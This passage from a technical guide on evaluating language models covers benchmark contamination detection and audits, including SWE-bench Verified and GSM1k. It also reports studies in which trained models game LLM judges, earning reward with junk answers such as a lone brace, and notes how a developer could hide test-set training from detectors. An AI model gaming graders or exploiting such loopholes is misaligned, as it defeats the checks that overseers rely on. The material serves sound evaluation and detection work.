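A critical study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the arena before the release. If all 27 had been equally good, the best one's score would have been about two standard errors too high by chance. The arena's operator disputed parts of the study and replied that its policy on pre-release testing was public and open to every developer, so a company that submitted more variants did not treat the others unfairly.

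The operator's response addresses fairness between developers better than it addresses what the rating means. Collecting new votes on the published model removes the effect of luck, but not of what a developer has learned about the voters' taste, because the new voters share that taste. The arena's remedy is style control, which adds answer length and formatting such as headings and lists to the regression behind the ratings, much like the correction to AlpacaEval. Features that are harder to count, such as a chatty tone, still affect the rating unless someone thinks to include them.

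### Testing the judge

A product team can repeat the gold and proxy experiment with its own staff as the gold standard. Every ten changes or so, staff compare the current version with the original on fresh tickets, without knowing which is which, and the team plots the current version's win rate according to the staff and according to the judge. Suppose the judge's figure rises from 60% to 70% to 78%, while the staff's figure goes from 56% to 59% to 55%. With 200 pairs at each point, the 4-point drop in the staff's figure could easily be chance, because the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, but the final 23-point gap between the judge and the staff is too large to be chance. The team should go back to an earlier version or change the judge, without waiting for proof that quality has fallen.

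If human labels are too expensive to collect that often, stronger judges can grade answers between rounds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models from different developers, which played no part in training, graded the same answers against the same list. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. At each check, some medical criteria were newly credited by the judge since the previous one. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at the start and 65% by the end.

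Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the answers had become worse. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the score kept rising until the end of training, and the panel rejected a fairly steady 15–21% of the new credits. The two judges had seemed less different before optimisation, when they agreed with the panel on 83% and 92% of medical criteria. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be under optimisation.

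Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were under the same model without the criteria. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak. Measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer.

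Swapping judges does not help if both work from the same flawed criteria. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the list, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the list. The list was the problem, since about 90% of its weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues show only that these changes occurred together, but the explanation is plausible and easy to check. The shop should occasionally show its judge, or better a person, two replies and ask which is better, without supplying any criteria.

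A team can also test the judge by submitting nonsense answers, such as empty replies, lone symbols, answers to a different ticket, and bare claims of success, and counting how many pass. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did this with 14 kinds of nonsense on 471 mathematics problems. One judge accepted a single opening brace as correct 63% of the time. The model it was built from accepted the brace only 13% of the time, although that model was less accurate on normal answers.

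A bad answer that the judge would accept does harm only if the model produces it. For each kind of bad answer, Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the judge's acceptance rate by how often the model gives that kind of answer before training. If 2% of a model's answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, about 3 of the 256 answers in each training step earn an undeserved reward. In all 12 of the main training runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

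The researchers had to plant the junk in the models' training data because the original model almost never produced any, and models trained without planted junk exploited nothing within 300 steps. The results therefore support using the method to rank known loopholes more than to predict whether a product will run into one. The models also exploited loopholes only on hard problems, where a junk answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so a team that audits its judge should include tickets that its assistant usually fails.

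A team can test its own monitoring the same way, by giving a judge a known bias and seeing whether anyone notices the effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for such experiments. Blocking a loophole once it turns up is less useful than it seems. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of junk with a simple rule, and each time the model went on to exploit another kind.

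## Signs of exposure in a model's own output (from 2023)

An overlap check needs the training data, which the sellers of closed models don't publish, so outsiders have to work from the model's behaviour instead. A model that trained on a test item may be able to recite it, may assign unusually high probability to its wording, or may answer it in almost the same words every time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* sorts the methods by the access they require. White-box methods use the model's weights, gray-box methods use the probabilities it gives to each token, and black-box methods use only the text it returns, which is often all a customer of a closed model gets.

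### Asking the model to finish a test item

The simplest test is to show the model the start of a test item and see whether it can supply the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Draw ten random items from one part of a benchmark, such as its test set.
2. Cut each item at a random point. Give the model the opening, the item's label if it has one, and the names of the benchmark and the part. Ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears there.
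3. Compare each completion with the original. GPT-4, given a few examples that people have judged, marks it as an exact match, a near-exact match or neither.
4. Treat the whole test set as contaminated if there is at least one exact match or at least two near-exact ones.

The researchers tried this on 14 parts of seven benchmarks. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts on all 14 when the model under test was GPT-4, and on 13 when it was GPT-3.5. They concluded that GPT-4 had seen test items from three of the benchmarks.

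The experts and GPT-4 read the same completions and applied the same rule, so their agreement shows only that GPT-4 can recognise a match. It doesn't show that a match reveals what was in the training data. A smaller experiment by Golchin and Surdeanu is better evidence that it does. They trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets that it had shown no sign of knowing, and it then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly.

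The method works only if nobody could guess the missing text. In one example, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the next sentence is "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly continued with "The cat waited at the top." But anyone who knew that the benchmark consists of puzzles about pronouns could have written that. Without the benchmark's name in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote something longer. The name may have triggered a memory, or it may only have indicated which format to use.

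The shop can avoid this problem by cutting its tickets just before a detail that can't be guessed. A model that has never seen a ticket has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing its random five-digit order number.

The method also assumes that the model will recite what it has memorised. Some models refuse to, and a model can benefit from a leaked item that it can't reproduce, so ten failed completions don't show that a test set hasn't leaked.

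### Scoring the least likely words

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method that doesn't require the model to recite anything. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and training on the text makes those words less surprising. The method, called Min-K% probability, has three steps:

1. Feed the text to the model and record the probability it gives to each token, given the tokens before it.
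2. Keep only the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues found that $k = 20$ worked best.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities. A higher score (closer to zero) suggests that the model has seen the text.

If $S$ is the set of tokens kept in step 2, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Take the ticket "My blue kettle arrived without its lid last Tuesday morning", and count each of its ten words as one token. With $k = 20$, only the two least likely words matter. To a model that has never seen the ticket, these might be "blue" and "kettle", with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004. The score is then $(\ln 0.001 + \ln 0.004)/2$, or −6.2. After training on the ticket, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.06, which gives a score of −3.4. (These probabilities are invented.)

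A score of −3.4 does not prove exposure by itself, because a common sentence such as "Thank you for your help" would score at least that high in any model. Evaluators need to compare the score with those of similar texts that the model has certainly not seen.

Researchers usually measure such a method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Shi and colleagues tested their method, Min-K%, on Wikipedia, with pages from before 2017 as seen text and pages about events from 2023 onwards as unseen text. It had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for scoring texts by the average probability of all their words.

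Min-K% did better in a test closer to a leaked eval set. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 27 million tokens of web text with benchmark items mixed in, and Min-K% separated these items from others in the same benchmarks with an AUC of 0.86. A simple average over all words reached 0.84, so focusing on the unlikely ones added little. The learning rate mattered far more. Reducing it to one tenth lowered the AUC on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.64.

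### Testing whether the model knows the order

Neither method has a known false-alarm rate. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that does. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model should not assign it a higher probability than any other order unless it was trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

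The basic version of the test works as follows:

1. Join the questions in their published order and record the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions $m$ times and record the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffled texts that the model finds more likely than the original, and compute

$$p = \frac{\text{number of more likely shuffles} + 1}{m + 1}$$

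If the original order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, $p$ is 0.01. For a model that never saw the file, the original is one of 100 random orders and has a 1% chance of coming first. An auditor who flags every model with a $p$ of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of clean models. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works. Even if a model gives higher scores to orders that put similar questions together, there is no reason for this to favour the published order.

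With $m$ shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would require a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into, say, 50 blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This makes the guarantee approximate, but a modest number of shuffles can produce extremely small values of $p$.

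To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, the detection threshold was about four copies. The test found little evidence of exposure in public models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The clearest result was a $p$ of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which is borderline given how many combinations they tested.

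The order test detects only copies of the file, or long stretches of it, in the original order, so it misses a file whose questions were shuffled before training, as is common in fine-tuning. Its guarantee fails if the order isn't arbitrary, as when questions are numbered or sorted by topic. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, and they advise anyone who creates a test set to shuffle it once before publishing. The shop could easily do the same with its eval file. The test needs token probabilities for the input text, so it is a gray-box method despite the paper's title.

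### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks it had released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

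Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's changes. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning described this parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and OpenAI takes the passage as evidence that the model knew the release notes. These notes aren't part of the benchmark, but knowing them would let the model anticipate what the tests check.

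OpenAI then automated the search. For every task, GPT-5 questioned three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference fix and hidden tests, and it had 15 turns to get task-specific details out of the other model. It could change its approach after each turn and write the opening words of the other model's reply, a technique called prefill. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the model, and OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand before publishing them.

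All three models reproduced details of some tasks, and Gemini's published example is the most convincing. Given only a task's ID, Gemini returned the substance of the bug report and the complete fix, including the file name, line numbers and new code. GPT-5.2 received a phrase about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote a condition that also covered a missing password, which the phrase hadn't mentioned.

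Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix was to delete exactly those lines. They were in the project's public code before the fix, and anyone attempting the task is given that code. The quotation shows that Claude had memorised part of the repository, but it is weaker evidence that Claude knew the solution.

Details this specific are hard to explain without exposure, so the audit is strong evidence that the models had trained on material from some of the tasks. It can't show whether that material came from copies of the benchmark or from the public repositories, though either would help the models on the test. OpenAI published examples without counts, so the audit also doesn't show how many tasks leaked or how much the leaks raised any model's score.

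The method's false alarm rate is also unknown. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, GPT-5 had up to 22,500 chances to get a lucky guess. A good control would be to run the same search on bugs that developers fixed after the models' training had ended. OpenAI's run on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, is the closest thing to such a control. It turned up fewer and milder cases and no complete fixes, which suggests that the search doesn't find the same level of contamination in every benchmark.

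OpenAI also found problems with the quality of the tests, a separate issue from exposure. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the bug report never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

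The 59.4% applies only to these 138 difficult tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could legitimately solve any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

The flawed tasks also made the leak easier to notice. A model that has never seen the fix is unlikely to pick the exact function name the tests require, so passing such a task is a sign of exposure.

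### Why single items give weak signals

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested Min-K% and four other methods on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 in any domain except computer code. Min-K%, which had averaged 0.72 in the earlier study, scored 0.52 on Wikipedia text with the largest model.

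Much of the difference probably comes from the dates of the texts. The earlier study had compared old Wikipedia pages with pages about events from 2023, so a method could succeed by recognising that a text was about recent events. Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same period. They attribute the weak signal that remained to two causes. Models see most of their pretraining data only about once, which leaves little trace, and unseen text usually overlaps with the training data. In the average unseen Wikipedia passage, about a third of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

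*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested whether the earlier methods were too crude, using an attack that needs much more compute because it trains many reference models for comparison. The attack worked on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The signal from a single pretraining text therefore seems to be weak however well it is measured. Duan and colleagues found that repeated training on the same text makes detection easier, so a leak into a small fine-tuning set should be easier to find.

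Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on language models, but only when it tests many documents together. Pooling documents makes a weak signal easier to detect. If the scores of seen and unseen items are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.55 means that seen items score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. Comparing $n$ suspect items with $n$ unseen ones then gives an expected test statistic of about $0.18\sqrt{n/2}$ if all the suspect items were seen. With 1,000 items on each side, this is 4.0, which is very strong evidence. With the shop's 200 tickets, it is 1.8, so even if all of them had leaked, the test would reach the usual 5% level only a little more than half the time.

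Pooling also magnifies any other difference between the two sets. If the suspect tickets are slightly easier to predict than the unseen ones, perhaps because they are shorter or more formal, the test will flag them as strongly as if the model had seen them.

### Signals that later training hides

Current models go through a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining and fine-tuning, and this can hide the evidence of an earlier leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions, including solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. It averaged 47.2%, against 38.4% for a version fine-tuned without the benchmark questions. At this stage, several detection methods worked fairly well, and the best had an average AUC of 0.89.

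The researchers then gave both versions a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions. The detection methods became less accurate on average and kept getting worse as training continued. The contaminated model's lead fell from 8.8 points to 5.0, so it kept most of its advantage even as the contamination became harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trace the decline in detection to a rule in common reinforcement learning methods that limits how far a single update can move the model. A simpler training method without the rule left the detection signals intact, and adding the rule to that method weakened them.

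In a second experiment, they took finished reasoning models and, as a last step, fine-tuned them on test questions with worked reasoning. Scores rose sharply, but almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not been trained on, so the two sets of questions no longer looked different. A developer could cheat this way, and current detection methods would probably miss it.

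### Three methods on 25 models

The most thorough check of these methods in realistic conditions is Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They tested three methods that pool evidence over a whole dataset, on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In 335 trials where they knew whether the model had trained on the data, the methods gave the right answer 201 times, or 60%. Adding up their results by method gives the following totals, with "uncertain" verdicts counted as wrong:

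| Method | What it compares | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Likelihood scores on the suspect set and on a set known to be unseen | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, but a language model writes the unseen set | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | The likelihood of an item with and without another item from the same set in front of it | 71 of 144 (49%) |

An example from the same dataset usually makes unfamiliar items easier for a model to predict, because it reveals their format and vocabulary. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example helps little and may even make the items harder to predict. CoDeC uses this difference to detect exposure. In the trials, it could roughly distinguish pretraining data from benchmarks the model had never trained on, but it usually couldn't distinguish a benchmark's training questions from its test questions.

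The trials on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public, show how misleading these methods can be. OLMo 2 had been trained on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set and reported exposure to the training questions of all three benchmarks, at all three model sizes. It was right in 12 of 18 trials, while always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15. This is probably because a benchmark's training and test questions differ slightly in style or difficulty, which the pooled test wrongly counted as evidence of exposure.

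Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is meant to avoid that problem by generating its own unseen text, but it needs far more data than a benchmark contains. When the generator was trained on only 2,000 documents, a simple classifier could easily distinguish its text from the real text. With nearly the full corpora, the method got 23 out of 32 answers correct, up from 12.

LLM Dataset Inference did much better when the suspect and unseen sets came from the same source. It was right in 28 of the 32 controlled trials on Pythia. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a clear record of the training data remains the best evidence and that statistical tests can only supplement it.

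### Detectors since late 2025

Some newer work tries to limit the damage from detection mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, combine several detectors to filter a test set. Their method keeps the false discovery rate, which is the share of retained items that are contaminated, below a limit that the user chooses. If the shop sets the limit at 10% and the filter keeps 150 of its 200 tickets, then on average no more than about 15 of the 150 should be contaminated. If the assistant does 20 points better on those 15, they raise the score by about 2 points, which the shop may find acceptable. But the weaker the detectors are, the more clean tickets the filter has to throw away to stay below the limit.

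Other researchers have looked for traces of reinforcement learning itself. Min-K% and similar methods work poorly here because this kind of training rewards correct answers and doesn't teach the model to predict a given text. However, a model often settles on one way of solving a problem it has practised. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, exploit this with a method called Self-Critique:

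1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most likely token. At each token, the auditor records the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write.
2. The model receives its own answer and an instruction to solve the problem in a different way. The auditor records the entropies again.
3. The auditor compares the two sequences of entropies. If they are very similar, the model probably practised the question during training.

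Tao and colleagues' entropy-based method raised the AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods, most of which performed close to random guessing. They call the setting black-box, but computing the entropies requires token probabilities, which many providers don't supply.

A simpler method needs only the text of the model's answers. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample several answers to the same question and count the edits needed to turn each answer into the one most like it. If the closest answers are almost identical, the model has probably seen the question. The shop could run this on any model, but similar answers aren't always a sign of exposure. A question about the returns deadline gets nearly the same answer every time because there is only one right answer.

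Auditors with access to a model's weights can use methods that aren't available to customers of a closed model. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces of reinforcement learning in the model's internal layers, and *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the model with a copy saved before that training began.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition to detect whether a code model had trained on a given file, and its results give a clearer idea of how much access to the model's weights helps. The organisers removed the easy cases by training a simple classifier on the words in each file and keeping only the files it got wrong. On these, methods based only on token probabilities had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61. The winner, SERSEM, used the model's internal activations and emphasised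 the parts of a file that people write in their own way, such as comments and long variable names. It reached 0.77 on one model and 0.75 on another that entrants did not have during development. Even with full access to the model, then, SERSEM misranked about one in four pairs of a file the model had trained on and one it had not. Only two teams submitted systems, so a larger contest might produce better results.

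The closest thing to a practical tool for customers is the method in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), which adapts CoDeC's idea to models that return only text. The tester gives the model the start of a document and asks for the next token, once with similar documents from the same dataset in front and once without. The tester then counts how often the extra documents turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and how often they do the reverse. In a patent text that one model had trained on, the extra documents helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11. In a newer patent text, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1.

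Only about one position in ten changes, so testing every token would waste money. Lau and colleagues instead choose 16 positions per document, from word sequences that the document shares with the extra documents. For 100 documents, this takes at most 3,200 calls. On 11 open models, the method distinguished datasets the model had trained on from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.73 for a test of verbatim recitation. The unseen datasets were newer, though, so this result could have the same weakness as the early Wikipedia test. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a difference in dates alone would not explain why extra documents make predictions worse.

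The method gave no clear results on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and the expected token appeared only about 1% of the time. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had very likely seen scored about the same as new ones from 2026. One reason may be that strong models already predict common text so well that extra documents barely change their predictions. The method also depends on prefill, which some providers have withdrawn from their newer models.

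### What a customer can test

Suppose the shop rents a closed model and wants to know whether its 200 eval tickets have leaked into the latest version. Public benchmarks don't offer a good unseen set for comparison, but the shop can make one. Before its first test run, it collects 400 tickets, assigns 200 at random to the eval set, and locks the rest away. Because the split is random, the two groups can't differ systematically in date, topic or style. This removes the cause of the false alarms on MMLU and DROP.

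When a new model version comes out, the shop sends both groups to the bare model, without its own prompt. The prompt has to go because engineers tuned it on the eval tickets, which could by itself make the model answer those tickets differently. The shop can then look for two signs of exposure:

- **Completions.** It cuts each ticket before an order number or another random detail and asks the model to continue. One correct order number is strong evidence of a leak.
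- **Repetition.** It samples five answers to each ticket and measures how similar they are. If the model has practised the eval tickets, its answers to them should vary less.

For the second sign, the shop can adapt the order test. It computes the difference in average similarity between the two groups, then randomly reassigns the 400 tickets to two groups 999 times and recomputes the difference each time. If only 20 of the random differences are at least as large as the real one, $p$ is 21/1,000, or about 2%. The guarantee against false alarms holds because the original assignment was also random. If the provider returns probabilities for the text it receives, the shop can compare Min-K% scores in the same way. The test also sends the locked-away tickets to the provider, so the shop should use only some of them each time or collect new ones.

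The shop can also check for exposure by adding a few invented tickets, modelled on the flawed SWE-bench tasks, whose reference answers each contain a random voucher code. It leaves these tickets out of the score. A model that produces one of the codes must have had access to the reference answers. The answers can leak even if the shop never publishes them, because a model judge often receives the reference answer along with the ticket, and the judge's provider may keep both.

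A positive result is a good reason to replace the eval set, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it. If the model completes none of 200 order numbers, the shop can be 95% confident that this prompt would recover fewer than about 1.5% of such details, but the model may still have learned how the tickets ended. With 200 tickets in each group, the repetition test could easily miss a weak effect. The shop therefore has good reason to also ask the provider in writing whether it trains on customers' requests. Even if there is a clear sign of exposure, the shop can't use it to work out how many points to subtract from the model's score. To estimate that, the shop has to score the model on tickets the model can't have seen.

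## Comparing scores on new and private tests (from 2024)

A more direct way to measure how much a leak adds to a score is to write a second test like the first and compare the same system's scores on both. This method requires only the system's answers and gives a result in points. Most of the work goes into ruling out the possibility that the new test is simply harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet was.

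### GSM1k

By 2024, many language models did so well on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, that researchers suspected leaks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a matching test called GSM1k at the data company Scale AI:

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. They used no language models.
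2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed, and 1,419 of the original 2,108 survived.
3. A further quality audit left 1,375.
4. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped problems until the answers in both tests were about equally large. This left 1,205.

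The team then checked whether the two tests were equally hard. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two old models not trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. None of these checks is very sensitive. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference, and models that old solve few such problems anyway. But a large difference would probably have shown up.

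The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or none. A model could overfit to GSM8K and still be able to do mathematics. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

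A drop doesn't show how a model got its advantage on the old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the text of GSM8K and found a correlation of 0.36, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. But Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfit models, gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose published training data contain a few GSM8K problems, showed hardly any drop. The researchers suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose the version of their model that did best on GSM8K. A new test can detect this kind of selection, which an overlap check would miss.

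The shop would struggle to detect a gap of this size with 200 tickets in each set. At pass rates around 80%, it would need about 1,000 old and 1,000 new tickets to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points.

### Correcting for difficulty

A second model can help separate a leak from a difference in difficulty. Suppose the shop's new model passes 90% of the old tickets and 82% of the new ones, while an older model, trained before the shop wrote either set, passes 80% and 77%. The older model lost 3 points without any leak, so a difference in difficulty would explain only about 3 of the 8 points the new model lost. This assumes that harder tickets lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which often isn't true. A model that passes nearly everything may lose very little on a slightly harder test.

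Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid this assumption by using many models:

1. Score about 20 reference models on the original test and on a similar new one, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Rank the scores on each test and pair them, best with best and worst with worst. Fit a smooth curve $H$ through the pairs, which converts a score on the new test into the score that would normally go with it on the original.
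3. Compute the suspect model's excess, $\delta = S_{\text{original}} - H(S_{\text{new}})$.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to see how large an excess chance could produce.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the original test, which is evidently harder, but the model actually scores 72% on it. That is 35 points above the expected score, while directly comparing the model's scores on the two tests would have shown a gap of only 12 points.

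They tested ConStat on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. With newly written questions as the comparison, ConStat detected 98% of these models. The best earlier method detected 71%, even with unrealistic help in setting its threshold. ConStat's estimates of the excess also closely matched the true excess ($r^2 = 0.94$), which the researchers could measure because they had trained on only half of each benchmark.

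Rewording the old questions is the easiest way to make a new test, but it misses much of the score inflation. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared the original benchmarks with versions reworded by GPT-4 Turbo, they found no inflation in any of the 20 reference models. With new questions of the same kind, they found five cases of inflation by 3 to 8 points. The largest was 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, where it scored only 39% in total. Among the models they had deliberately contaminated with GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones.

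Comparing a model's scores on two different benchmarks can produce gaps that have nothing to do with leaks. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its results on MathQA, another mathematics test, would predict. But GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while the MathQA setup required it to choose an option immediately.

ConStat and GSM1k both found that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated. GSM1k also found inflation for Phi-2, but ConStat found no significant inflation for that model when it used new questions of the same kind. ConStat notes that small differences between GSM8K and GSM1k may explain some of the drops in score from one to the other. However, ConStat measures inflation only relative to reference models, so it underestimates the leak if those models also saw the test.

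The shop would have this problem if it tested for a leak through its prompt. An engineer who tuned the prompt on the old tickets may have raised every model's score on them. If the shop ran all the reference models with this prompt, the curve would already include that advantage, so the result would not show the leak. The shop should instead compare the current prompt with one written before anyone had read the old tickets.

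### Tests renewed by date

Some benchmarks record when each question first appeared, so evaluators can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems from online contests. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) analysed 1,055 of these problems and found signs of leakage for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each model's own cutoff (p = 0.023 and 0.017), but not at other dates. Checking other dates helps rule out the possibility that the contests had become harder, which should have lowered both models' scores from the same date.

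Newer models may not show such a drop. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden change in the scores of six model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on programming problems sorted by year. But it plotted the average score over all problems released since a given year. This can smooth out a drop at one date, so the result is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

LiveBench, a broader benchmark, adds questions from recent sources every month. Such tests rely on the assumption that a model can't know the answer to a question written after its cutoff. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption for fact-checking. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025, after GPT-5.2's cutoff in August. Six models each wrote a fact-checking article from memory about every claim, and the researchers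 measured how well its evidence matched that in the human fact-checker's article.

Between 17% and 29% of the claims had a match close enough to count as potential contamination. Many new claims repeated old ones or could be checked against facts that had been public for years. Fact-checking systems' F1 scores, averaged over the possible verdicts, were up to 11.3 points higher on the flagged claims than on the rest. Some of this difference may arise because familiar claims are easier to check anyway. The flags are also approximate, since the two embedding-based measures agreed with human reviewers on only 76% and 82% of a sample.

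The shop's new tickets have the same weakness. A ticket written yesterday may ask about a returns deadline that has been on the shop's website for years. If the test is meant to check whether the assistant looks up the current policy, the shop should include questions about rules that have changed since the model's training cutoff.

### When the fall after the cutoff disappears

A lack of decline after the cutoff doesn't show that a test is clean. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn their theorems into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better.

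The researchers then removed important terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. This time, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. On abstracts from an earlier dataset, the accuracy of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Some difference is unsurprising, because memory helps much more with filling in an abstract's exact words than with doing a long calculation.

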